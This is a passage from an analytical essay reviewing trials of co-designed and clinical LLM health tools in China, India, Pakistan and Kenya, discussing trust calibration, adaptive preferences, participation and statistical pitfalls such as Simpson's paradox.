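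The trial's final analysis included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two large hospitals in western China. Patients were randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help, or go without it. Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes with PreA alone, a 28.7% reduction (95% interval 22.7 to 34.8%). Help from staff made no detectable difference. On five-point scales, patients' ratings of how easily they could communicate rose from 3.44 to 3.99, and doctors' ratings of how much the report helped rose from 1.73 to 3.69.

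In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) considers the time saving the trial's most reliable result. The doctors' ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the report for the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex, and almost any summary would have been more useful. Patients also knew whether they had used PreA, which may have influenced their answers.

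Basu adds that PreA moved some of the work to patients. Using the trial's averages:

- **Doctor's time per patient:** 4.41 minutes of consultation plus 0.07 of reading came to 4.48 minutes without PreA. With it, 3.14 plus 0.25 came to 3.39 minutes, a saving of about 1.1 minutes.
- **Patient's time in conversation:** this rose from 4.41 minutes to 6.65, made up of 3.51 minutes with PreA and 3.14 with the doctor.

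Patients were waiting for about half an hour anyway, so the extra 2.2 minutes may have mattered little to most of them. They were also more satisfied with PreA than without it. But a four-minute consultation was already short, and shortening it further mainly benefits a hospital that wants to see more people. Tao and colleagues did not check whether the specialists' diagnoses were correct, whether patients had to return or whether anyone came to harm. The trial compared having PreA with not having it, so, as with P&P Care, it did not test co-design.

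### Should a tool copy local practice or improve it?

The direct evidence for co-design comes from a simulation that Tao and colleagues ran before the trial. They recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres in the 11 provinces and fine-tuned a copy of PreA on the transcripts. Both versions then interviewed 300 virtual patients, programs playing people with invented illnesses. Experts scored the resulting reports from 1 to 5.

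| | Co-designed PreA | PreA fine-tuned on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The fine-tuned version offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases, and in 39% it failed to suggest tests the patient needed. It also sounded unfriendly. Tao and colleagues attribute these faults to the recordings, in which hurried clinicians did the same. The average consultation lasted less than four minutes in every province.

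Tao and colleagues therefore ask whether an LLM should reflect local practice or help to reform it. Recordings show what clinicians do, which is a revealed preference as defined in the opening section. A doctor with 60 people waiting may skip questions that she would ask if she had time. Training a chatbot on her transcripts makes those omissions permanent, even though the chatbot doesn't have her time constraints.

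Local habits can also have good reasons. Suppose a village doctor never orders a certain blood test for diabetes. She may have forgotten the guideline, or the nearest laboratory may be three hours away. The transcript looks the same in both cases. A chatbot should correct her habit in the first case and respect it in the second, and the developers can learn which case it is only by asking her. I find this a stronger argument for co-design than the simulation's scores.

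The simulation cannot settle the question, partly because the losing model was also co-designed. That model had been fine-tuned on rushed consultations, and it followed the habits it learned from them where they conflicted with its co-designed instructions. This shows that such training can undo good instructions, but leaves open whether patients and nurses are needed to write them, because no version used a prompt written by clinical experts alone.

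The scoring also put the fine-tuned version at a disadvantage. The experts marked reports for completeness, appropriateness and clinical relevance, so a model that faithfully copied incomplete consultations was bound to score lower. Tao and colleagues also faulted the fine-tuned version for departing from guidelines. The same experts had helped to refine PreA, using another 300 virtual patients from the same batch.

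Virtual patients also can't show what happens next, such as whether a real patient leaves the queue, runs out of money for a test or takes the wrong medicine. Basu treats the result as a hypothesis worth testing, and as a reason to avoid training on raw local recordings but not all local data. A carefully chosen set of good local consultations might have done much better.

### A trial of co-design itself

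Testing co-design would require at least two tools that differ in who helped make them. In a hypothetical trial, 20 counties each get a development team, and every team has the same model, the same budget and four months to build a chatbot. Ten teams, chosen at random, work with residents throughout. The other ten rely on clinical experts and ordinary user testing. Then 100 patients in each county use the local chatbot, and assessors who took no part in the design compare the results.

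The number of teams (20) matters more than the number of patients (2,000), as in trials that assign whole classrooms. With only two teams, nobody could separate the effect of co-design from that of one unusually good engineer. Twenty teams are expensive, which may help explain why developers prefer to test a finished product.

A cheaper trial would build one chatbot with the residents' requests and another without them, and randomly assign patients to one or the other. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) similarly tested an assistant that leads patients through set steps before an appointment against a control LLM. The chatbot trial would show whether the requests helped, but not whether experts would have thought of them too. To find that out, before the first workshop the experts could list every change they planned. Any useful requests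 missing from that list would be a fair measure of what the residents added.

The choice of outcomes can also bias a trial. The co-designed version has an advantage if residents choose all the outcomes and may be at a disadvantage if doctors do, so a fair trial would include some chosen by each group.

The trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone leaves the same gap for schools. It compared classes that had the AI tutor with classes that did not, so the result cannot show whether teachers and pupils should help design one. A school version of the cheaper trial would be fairly simple. Local teachers and pupils would rewrite a maths tutor's hints and examples, classes would be randomly assigned the rewritten tutor or the developer's original, and all pupils would sit the same test. Deciding whose requests to build would be harder when pupils ask for answers and teachers ask for more questions.

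### When the decision comes first

Co-design may improve a tool without giving people a say in whether to have it at all. Critics of foreign aid made this objection long before LLMs existed. *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (Cooke and Kothari, 2001) collected the work of social scientists who thought that participation often served the powerful. According to *Tyranny/Transformation* (Christens and Speer, 2006), they charged that funders keep control and use meetings to lend credibility to decisions they have already made. They also argued that open meetings favour people who already have influence in a village, since others speak up at their own risk, and that participation had become so popular that nobody considered alternatives, such as relying on expertise.

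P&P Care shows how this can happen without bad intentions. The team reports that it showed residents existing AI health tools and asked how such a tool could be useful to them. Residents politely said the tools weren't useful, and the team built a better one. That may have been the right response, but the question did not allow for residents who would rather have a doctor. Eight of the twelve patients said they valued long-term help with living with a disease more than relief from a single symptom. The trial gave each person only one consultation, so it cannot show whether they got that help.

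Arnstein described the same problem. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children. The mothers did not know that free health insurance was an option, so they asked for something small that they might get.

A team with money for a chatbot cannot send a doctor, and workshops on options that nobody can deliver would be wasteful. But the team can tell residents at the start what is already fixed, and residents can then decide whether the rest is worth their time.

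Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the misuse of such exercises "participation-washing". They distinguish three kinds of participation: work such as labelling data, short consultations, and long partnerships that aim at justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) relates these kinds to Arnstein's ladder. Sloane and colleagues' most useful point is that a software company profits by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, whereas consultation has to start again in each place. Companies therefore tend to pay for consultation early and stop as the product spreads. P&P Care's team partly avoided this by running a second pilot with 50 patients in the ten provinces outside Beijing.

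Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the problem to the British Empire, which ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs to make its orders appear to have local authority. They also argue that workshops run by companies cannot replace democratic decisions. On that view, a panel of patients can improve a diagnostic chatbot, but it cannot authorise a government to put one in every public clinic.

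Yet Birhane and colleagues want more participation, and they describe cases where people had real control. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days. They refused to give companies the recordings, and they insist that Māori people build any technology based on them. Philadelphia's residents had similar leverage, because the city wanted their endorsement. In both cases, people held something a more powerful organisation needed. If a patient leaves a design workshop, the developer can easily invite someone else. Arnstein found that residents had gained a significant share of power in only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities, and that in all but one of these they had to demand it.

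Barry Knight, reviewing Cooke and Kothari's book for *Alliance* magazine, thought there was a case to make against participation but that the book failed to make it. Contributors to a later collection, edited by Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan, accept much of Cooke and Kothari's criticism. According to Christens and Speer, the contributors think that participation can shift power under the right conditions, including a government that responds to its citizens, and that claims for other projects should be more modest. Christens and Speer would use experiments to settle more of the argument.

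An experiment might still miss part of the benefit because, as Birhane and colleagues point out, participants may gain confidence, skills and contacts, which are hard to count. One could also argue that people should have a say over a tool that advises them about their bodies, whether or not this raises its scores. On that view, a trial in which co-design made no difference would weaken the case for workshops as a way to improve software, but not the case for a veto.

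Outsiders could judge these claims more easily if developers kept a record of requests. In *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement*, Jaiswal, Ma and Lebouché (2025) draw on their work on a health chatbot called MARVIN to recommend logging decisions openly. Li and colleagues mostly report requests they accepted. A list of those they refused, with reasons, would show more about who was in charge.

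### Who is invited, and who is paid

Birhane and colleagues observe that invitations to take part usually miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, lack free time or do not belong to the right networks. Arnstein saw this in the Model Cities program, where the residents on committees tended to be upwardly mobile working people, whose approval was little evidence of what the unemployed or the young wanted.

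P&P Care's team worked to include people with little schooling, but it held the first workshops in Beijing, and the same 36 people commented on the tutorials. Rural participants later gained less from those tutorials, and Li and colleagues suggest they may have engaged less with them. The trial can't show whether rural designers would have made better tutorials. The speech software covers more than 200 Chinese dialects, but Li and colleagues warn that it may serve some rural and minority speakers badly.

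Someone has to choose whom to invite. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies the "brokers" who stand between developers and communities and manage the differences in power between them. For P&P Care, three community health workers with more than six years of community work helped run the workshops. Such workers know who is ill and who is willing to talk, but they may unintentionally invite the neighbours who are easiest to work with.

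Pay affects who can take part. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the person surveying her earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. Most Model Cities residents did not know they could claim back babysitting and transport costs. Philadelphia's organisation paid its leaders $7 a meeting, roughly $60 in today's money. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, let people opt out and offer compensation even for routine work such as correcting a system's mistakes.

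The main articles on P&P Care and PreA do not mention paying the people who helped with the design. PreA could make money. Basu notes that it is protected intellectual property, that licensing talks are under way, and that Tencent, the company behind WeChat, supplied computing and technical support. Any patients and nurses who improved it for free would have a reasonable claim to some of the proceeds.

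Paying people to take part costs little. Paying 36 people $30 for each of eight workshops would cost $8,640, about 0.3% of one of EVAH's largest grants.

But payment can distort what people say, as it may have with Myna's testers. Christens and Speer describe villagers who learned to tell planners what would bring jobs and money. A developer can reduce this risk by paying people for attending, whatever they say, and letting an independent group hand out the money.

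Philadelphia's residents also had expert help that a meeting fee could not buy. Their organisation received more than $20,000 a month from the programme and used part of it to hire its own planners, who could study the city's proposals before anyone agreed to them. Patients asked to approve a system prompt would need similar help, because few of them could tell from reading it how the chatbot would behave.

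## What should a tool follow when users' preferences and their interests differ?

People who help design a chatbot will mostly ask for one they would enjoy using, and that is usually a good reason to build it. But a study in Rajasthan suggests that health workers can be worst at catching mistakes made by the chatbot they like best.

### Four voices for the same advice

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed four mock WhatsApp chatbots to 61 ASHAs, India's community health workers. All four gave the same advice but framed it differently. For example, every version said that babies should have BCG, a vaccine against tuberculosis, at birth or, failing that, within their first year. The neutral version said only this. The peer-statistics version said that 84% of ASHAs in the reader's area give it at birth. The peer-story version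 credited the advice to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area". The department version cited the state Health Department's guidelines and carried the department's emblem.

Each ASHA saw the four versions in two pairs and chose a favourite from each. She then read four questions with a chatbot's answers and said whether she would follow the advice. About half the answers contained deliberate mistakes. Two of the questions were clear, such as when to give a vaccine. The other two were ambiguous because the answer from her training often clashed with village life, as when a family opposes a hospital birth.

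To measure whether the women could tell good advice from bad, Wadhwa and colleagues used calibrated trust:

calibrated trust = rate of following correct advice − rate of following incorrect advice

Someone who follows every correct answer and no incorrect ones scores 100 percentage points, while someone who follows every answer or none scores zero. A negative score means the person follows incorrect answers more often than correct ones. On its own, the second rate in the formula measures overreliance.

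| Voice | Times chosen, out of 61 | Clear cases: followed correct / incorrect advice | Calibrated trust | Ambiguous cases: followed correct / incorrect advice | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 81.8% / 55.6% | 26.3 | 85.7% / 53.3% | 32.4 |
| Peer statistics | 36 | 86.7% / 57.1% | 29.5 | 71.4% / 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Peer story | 53 | 75.0% / 90.0% | −15.0 | 93.8% / 100.0% | −6.2 |
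| Health department | 11 | 90.5% / 9.1% | 81.4 | 88.9% / 7.1% | 81.8 |

The ASHAs clearly liked the peer story best. The estimated odds of their choosing it over the neutral version were 7.4 to 1, with an interval from about 3 to 18. The odds for the department's version were 0.4 to 1.

They had good reasons. One ASHA said she could ask the friendly version about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. Another had stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for typing 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. A chatbot that such a worker is willing to ask questions has an advantage that calibrated trust does not measure.

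But the friendly voice also made the women less careful. Based on the percentages, they followed 34 of the 36 incorrect answers in the peer story's voice and only two of the 25 in the department's. One ASHA read the incorrect advice that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this, but the chatbot added that a colleague from her own health centre had advised the same, so she supposed the rule had changed since her training.

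Wadhwa and colleagues think the official tone made workers pause and compare the advice with what they knew. I suspect part of the explanation is simpler. An ASHA who remembers the guidelines can see that a chatbot has misquoted them, but she can hardly dispute a story about a colleague, because the colleague may have done what it describes. If so, using the department's voice helps workers catch errors only on topics they have studied. On an unfamiliar topic, it could make errors more persuasive, as it might for the ASHABot user who trusted whatever the government said.

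The study is too small to settle this. Each percentage in the table rests on only 11 to 21 answers, so the true values behind the peer story's negative scores could easily be zero. The department's lead over the neutral version is firmer, at least in the clear cases. The paper repeats the same test results for the ambiguous cases, but they match only the percentages for the clear ones. The chatbots were also static pictures of a single exchange. Over months of real use, workers might learn to doubt a friendly chatbot that had misled them, or stop paying attention to an official one.

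Wadhwa and colleagues recommend that a chatbot change its voice according to what a worker is doing. It could sound like a peer while she explores a topic, then cite the guidelines when she is about to give a dose or refer a patient. They also suggest combining the two, so that the chatbot ends Radhika's story by noting that the guidelines give the same advice. They have not tested this combination, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive by presenting it as backed by both a peer and the guidelines. A chatbot in daily use would also need real stories and statistics. The researchers invented theirs and told the women so afterwards, but a charity that used invented ones in its daily work would be deceiving its own staff.

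### When the better-liked tool scores worse

Suppose a charity tests a warm chatbot and a formal one with 100 health workers, and 80 prefer the warm one. Each chatbot gives 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers.

- **Warm:** workers follow 48 correct answers (96%) and 40 incorrect ones (80%). Calibrated trust is 96 − 80 = 16 points.
- **Formal:** workers follow 42 correct answers (84%) and 10 incorrect ones (20%). Calibrated trust is 84 − 20 = 64 points.

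The formal chatbot does much better on this measure, but real chatbots are not wrong half the time. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. With the formal chatbot, workers would follow 60 fewer wrong answers but ignore 108 more correct ones. The formal chatbot would therefore do more good only if following a wrong answer is, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as ignoring a correct one. If only ten answers in 1,000 were wrong, workers would follow six fewer wrong answers and ignore about 119 more correct ones, so following a wrong answer would have to be nearly 20 times as harmful.

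Wadhwa and colleagues argue that ignoring correct advice is usually less dangerous than following wrong advice, because the worker falls back on her training and her colleagues. That is true of a vaccine she already knows how to schedule, but not when the chatbot correctly tells her to send a bleeding woman to hospital and she would otherwise wait until morning. A charity choosing between two voices should therefore consider how often the tool is wrong, and about what, as well as how well workers' trust is calibrated.

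The measure also depends on who decides what is correct. In the ambiguous cases, the researchers took the answers from official training material. One "incorrect" answer told the ASHA to stop trying to persuade a family that refuses a hospital birth. Someone who thinks families should make such decisions would not consider it a mistake to follow that advice.

### When relatives share the phone and the decision

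*Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai*, whose Urdu title means roughly "there are no questions", reports on a WhatsApp chatbot that researchers offered to 48 pregnant women in Lahore, Pakistan, in July and August 2025. By September, only nine had used it, and only five of those had used it more than once.

About 71% of the women had their own smartphone, but many did not control it. Husbands took phones out of the house, in-laws monitored them, and children interrupted chats. Some women asked a mother-in-law or sister-in-law to sit with them while they tried the chatbot.

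One 20-year-old asked whether using the chatbot would cause a problem in her household. The researchers assured her that her chats would stay private. She replied that she understood and liked the chatbot, but was asking whether its advice would have any effect at home. Privacy could not solve her problem, because advice to rest more, for example, is useless to a woman who cannot act on it without her mother-in-law's agreement.

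Relatives could be obstacles, but they also paid the fees, arranged transport and remembered what the doctor had said. When a young pharmacist told her mother and mother-in-law that she was in pain during her first pregnancy, they said that this was normal or that she was avoiding work. She liked the chatbot because it sounded like a doctor. Another woman, expecting her second child, relied mainly on her sister-in-law's experience and might have found a chatbot that excluded her family less useful.

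In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) describes the household as a "cooperative conflict", in which people gain by cooperating but disagree over how to share the gains. The outcome depends partly on whose contribution the family recognises. A pregnant woman who earns no money may have little say in whether the family pays her fare to the hospital, even if she does most of the housework.

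*Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* proposes letting the woman choose what to share and with whom. She might have the chatbot send her husband reminders about her iron tablets but keep her other questions private. If she says she feels dizzy, the chatbot could, with her permission, send her exact words to a clinician, so that no relative can dismiss them as drama before the clinician sees them.

I think this is the right starting point, because it treats relatives as helpers she appoints. But it assumes she can refuse them. A husband who holds the phone can open every chat, and a sharing menu may prompt him to ask why she has not shared more. The chatbot also cannot tell who is typing. Someone who asks whether a woman in her seventh month of pregnancy can carry water may be the woman herself or the mother-in-law who wants her to carry it. A careful answer would be safe for either to read, stating the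 medical risk plainly and revealing nothing the woman had asked before.

The study leaves open when a chatbot should go along with a family's authority and when it should resist. It is also weak evidence about families in general, because most of the women were patients at one teaching hospital and few used the chatbot.

### Preferences that people have adapted

One of the Lahore women, a teacher in her ninth month of pregnancy, was in hospital with gestational diabetes. She had been struggling to breathe but had not sought help because she believed this was "just what a mother has to endure". A chatbot that followed her apparent preference would not have urged her to seek help.

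*Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* recommends that designers accept endurance and silence as ways of taking part. In one example, a woman types that she is "sometimes tired", and the chatbot reassures her that this is common and suggests gentle ways to manage her energy, without asking diagnostic questions. The reply is kind and suits how many of the women spoke. But tiredness can be a sign of anaemia, and a chatbot that never asks diagnostic questions could miss this easily treated illness.

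Philosophers would ask whether the teacher's silence reflected an adaptive preference. Jon Elster illustrates the idea with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argues that this happens unconsciously and makes the preference irrational.

Sen was more concerned with how we judge whether people are doing well. A hungry and ill person can still report being satisfied if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies", a phrase Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Satisfaction surveys for AI tools have the same problem, because people who expect little from a clinic may give a poor chatbot high marks. Co-design can have it too, as Robeyns points out that a group with low aspirations may not list important things because it thinks they are out of reach.

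The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further, arguing in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts her example of Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's beatings were painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum proposes instead a list of central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, and concedes that the list goes against what some women want for themselves. The aim, though, is to give people these options without making them use them. On this view, a government should make sure that a pregnant woman can get to a hospital but should not force her to go.

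Serene Khader's definition has three parts. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she might change it if she examined it and her conditions improved. Khader does not think that such a person is irrational or has lost her autonomy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes three mistakes that, according to Khader, outsiders make when they look for these preferences:

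- They mistake a lack of options for a state of mind. A woman who never goes to the clinic may have no bus fare.
- They overlook a trade-off. A woman may accept unprotected sex and the risk of HIV because refusing could cost her income and her physical safety.
- They take an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

A chatbot is prone to all three mistakes, because it usually sees only a few lines of text and knows nothing about the bus.

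### Does the label let outsiders ignore poor people?

If a foreign expert may call a poor woman's preference adaptive, the expert can take her agreement as support for a plan and her objection as evidence that she needs it, so nothing she says can count against it. Uma Narayan, a philosopher who has written about Indian women living in seclusion, warns against treating them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". The women she describes knew that seclusion limited their education and movement, but they also valued the modesty and standing it gave them. Narayan would treat any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless it resulted from a serious impairment or outright coercion.

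Narayan's rule is a good one for limiting what a state may do to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that most feminist philosophers want a fuller account, because oppressive norms can weaken a person's ability to choose even when no one coerces her. A chatbot also has trouble applying the rule because it cannot see whether someone is coercing the person typing.

There is some evidence that people adapt their preferences to deprivation, but it is limited. Robeyns cites a study by Tania Burchardt of people born in Britain in 1970. Among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed. So adaptation also happens in rich countries, and designers in London or San Francisco may adapt too. But David Clark's review of development research found only limited support for the idea that adaptation is widespread.

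Khader answers the charge by recommending deliberation with the people concerned. Someone who suspects an adaptive preference should ask the people who hold it how it affects their lives and look for changes with them. I find this convincing as long as the outsider can lose the argument, because a conversation that can end only when the woman agrees is persuasion rather than deliberation.

The reviewer of Khader's book has a different doubt. If a woman is sensibly making the best of bad conditions, nothing is wrong with her preference, and the reviewer questions why it should be called adaptive. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice*, a 2020 article, similarly argues for separating the states of mind the term covers. The distinction matters for a tool because different states call for different responses. If the Lahore teacher had a false belief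 about breathlessness, a chatbot could have corrected it in a sentence. If she knew the danger but could not afford a day at the hospital, she needed money or transport. If she understood the risk, had the means to go and still preferred to stay at home, the chatbot would have had little to correct.

### One birth under four rules

A designer has to turn all this into instructions for the tool. One of Wadhwa and colleagues' ambiguous questions concerned a mother who wants to give birth in a hospital although her family resists. In an invented continuation, the mother-in-law of this woman, Meena, wants a home birth attended by the woman who delivered Meena's husband. Three weeks before the baby is due, Meena tells her ASHA that she now prefers a home birth too. The ASHA asks a chatbot what to do.

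| Rule | The chatbot's advice to the ASHA | Whose view decides |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the user | Help Meena to prepare for a home birth | Meena's, as she states it today |
| Follow the community's norm | Families here usually decide, so accept their decision | That of the people who set the custom |
| Follow official guidance | Keep counselling firmly for a hospital birth | The health department's |
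| Inform and leave the choice open | Talk to Meena alone, explain the risks, offer practical help and support what she decides | Meena's, once she has the facts |

**Following the user** protects Meena from experts who think they know her mind. But the person using the chatbot is the ASHA, who may just want to avoid a quarrel with the family. Even if the designer decides that Meena's wishes count, she has expressed two different wishes, and the later one may only mean that she is tired of arguing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the deeper problem that a system that aims to satisfy stated preferences can also succeed by changing them. If the chatbot had won Meena over with a touching story about a neighbour's home birth, it could then fulfil her new wish and record a satisfied user.

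A tool could follow **the community's norm**, since local practice contains useful knowledge, such as which families will accept a hospital birth if an aunt can come along. But a custom can reflect a shortage, like the hurried consultations that PreA's developers recorded in China. Following custom also gives the most weight to people who already have authority, which Meena does not have in this house. And an appeal to what others do can support any advice. One version of the mock-ups included the claim that 81% of local ASHAs keep counselling when a family hesitates, and another included the claim that 81% stop.

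*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would let AI adapt to local conventions and to reasonable trade-offs between values, provided it meets minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Under these standards, the chatbot could not play down the dangers of a home birth to please the family. The standards do not settle whether Meena or her mother-in-law should decide, because people disagree about which trade-offs are reasonable here.

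A tool could **follow official guidance**. This is the easiest rule for a ministry to check, and the ASHAs in the study were good at spotting errors in the department's voice. The guidance is probably right that Meena would be safer in a hospital, but it includes much less on how to get her there. One ASHA told the researchers that the official voice reminded her of her duty to keep trying, but that "sometimes you can't push" because a family is aggressive and does not want her involved. If an ASHA pushes too hard, the family may not let her in again, and Meena could lose her check-ups too. A government may also have its own aims, as India's history of sterilisation shows.

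**Inform and leave the choice open.** The chatbot would suggest that the ASHA find a moment alone with Meena and ask what changed. It would say that a hospital is safer, explain why in words Meena could repeat to her mother-in-law, and ask what stands in the way. If the answer is the fare or the fear of being alone, the ASHA can look for transport or ask whether a relative may stay with her. If Meena still chooses home, the ASHA would help her find a trained attendant, teach the family the danger signs and arrange a way to reach a hospital at night.

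This rule takes more of the ASHA's time than any other, and in a crowded house she may never get to talk to Meena alone. It also needs a limit, because without one it becomes a more polite version of the official rule. I would have the chatbot advise one full conversation and one later check that nothing has changed, then tell the ASHA to stop persuading Meena and help her.

I think informing is the best default for a decision like Meena's, where she bears the risk and has reasons of her own. It is a poor rule for a drug dose, where the ASHA needs the official figure and nobody's preference should change it. It is also a poor rule for an emergency. The Lahore doctors said they speak gently in the outpatient clinic and bluntly in the labour room, and a chatbot should make the same switch. If Meena starts to bleed heavily at home, it should tell the family to take her to hospital immediately,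 even if she had chosen to stay home.

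## Did the clinical assistants help patients, and who defined help?

Two large studies at Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic chain that runs AI Consult, looked at both the quality of care and what happened to patients. In each, doctors who reviewed the clinicians' notes judged that care was better with the tool, but neither study showed that patients recovered more often.

### How clinicians shaped AI Consult

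Penda's first electronic adviser, introduced in 2019, did not use AI. It gave fixed reminders for some common conditions, and Korom and colleagues report that it raised adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national level, to over 90% within a year. But it left out many conditions. In February 2024, Penda added a button that sent a clinician's notes to an LLM for comment.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied the button's first eight months, when its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. They also spoke to 42 staff, some of whom had at first feared that the AI would replace them. Clinicians found the early answers too long, so Penda offered a one-paragraph summary, which became the most popular option. Clinicians also wanted advice closer to the health ministry's protocols. The tool's advice sometimes differed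 from these on fluids for dehydration or drugs for diabetes. The tool also recommended medicines that Kenya does not have and misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

Some clinicians pressed the button only for difficult cases, so the tool could not catch mistakes in cases that looked easy. The second version, launched in January 2025, therefore runs automatically at set points in the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal, which means clinicians lost some control over when to consult the AI.

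Penda settled many of the tool's details based on how clinicians reacted. At first, it tried checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also added a green tick to show that there was no warning, because clinicians had been waiting to see whether one would appear.

In a survey during the 2025 study, one clinician asked for Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. For the later trial, Penda designed the system prompt to follow Kenya's national treatment guidelines.

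In one case, the tool worked as intended. A 17-month-old had watery diarrhoea, and a stool test found no parasites. The clinician prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic. After a red alert that the child did not need metronidazole, the clinician removed it and kept the other two treatments.

### The study of nearly 40,000 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda turned on AI Consult for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and had 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

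These reductions are relative; the study's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the raters' standard, around half of patients received a faulty treatment plan even with the tool. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, only 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and colds and stomach upsets usually pass without good treatment. Even so, the number of errors in the notes is evidently a poor guide to how patients feel a week later.

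The software alone also does not explain the reductions. During the first month, when Penda trained clinicians but did not press them to respond to alerts, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger effect came after Penda fixed problems with the software, began coaching clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. By the end, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% for colleagues who were not shown their alerts.

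Ten of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. The blind ratings and published analysis code offer some protection against bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result. OpenAI presented Penda's rollout as "an early template for the safe and effective use of LLMs". Robert Korom of Penda told Time that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda", although the study had not shown a benefit to patients.

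The raters also had only the notes to judge from. AI Consult uses the same notes and often prompts clinicians to add detail. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who asks about fever but does not record the answer looks careless to a rater. If an alert prompts her to record it, her score improves but the patient's care stays the same. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore come from better record-keeping.

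Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the notes. Its grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' grades. They suggest the difference may be because an LLM had already checked the notes during the visit. Clinicians who revise their notes until one OpenAI model no longer flags problems will probably get good grades from another.

### A trial that counted failures

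The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested more directly whether patients benefited. PATH, a Seattle health charity, sponsored the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 52 of the officers to have AI Consult.

Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient's clinician was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Independent Kenyan family doctors decided which reports counted as failures.

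Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio from the opening section, 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), favoured the tool. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which a reader could easily take to mean that the AI group had fewer failures.

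The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Kawangware supplied 24 without it and 329 with it. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, mostly mild illness | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
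| Clinic B, sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 128 of 4,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 136 of 5,000 (2.7%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic but appears to raise them overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion, and the trial's main analysis did roughly this.

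The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it also has weaknesses. A clinic with 24 patients in one group provides little evidence about the tool, because a 2% failure rate would probably produce no more than one failure there. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but these estimates are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average for all the clinics.

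The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

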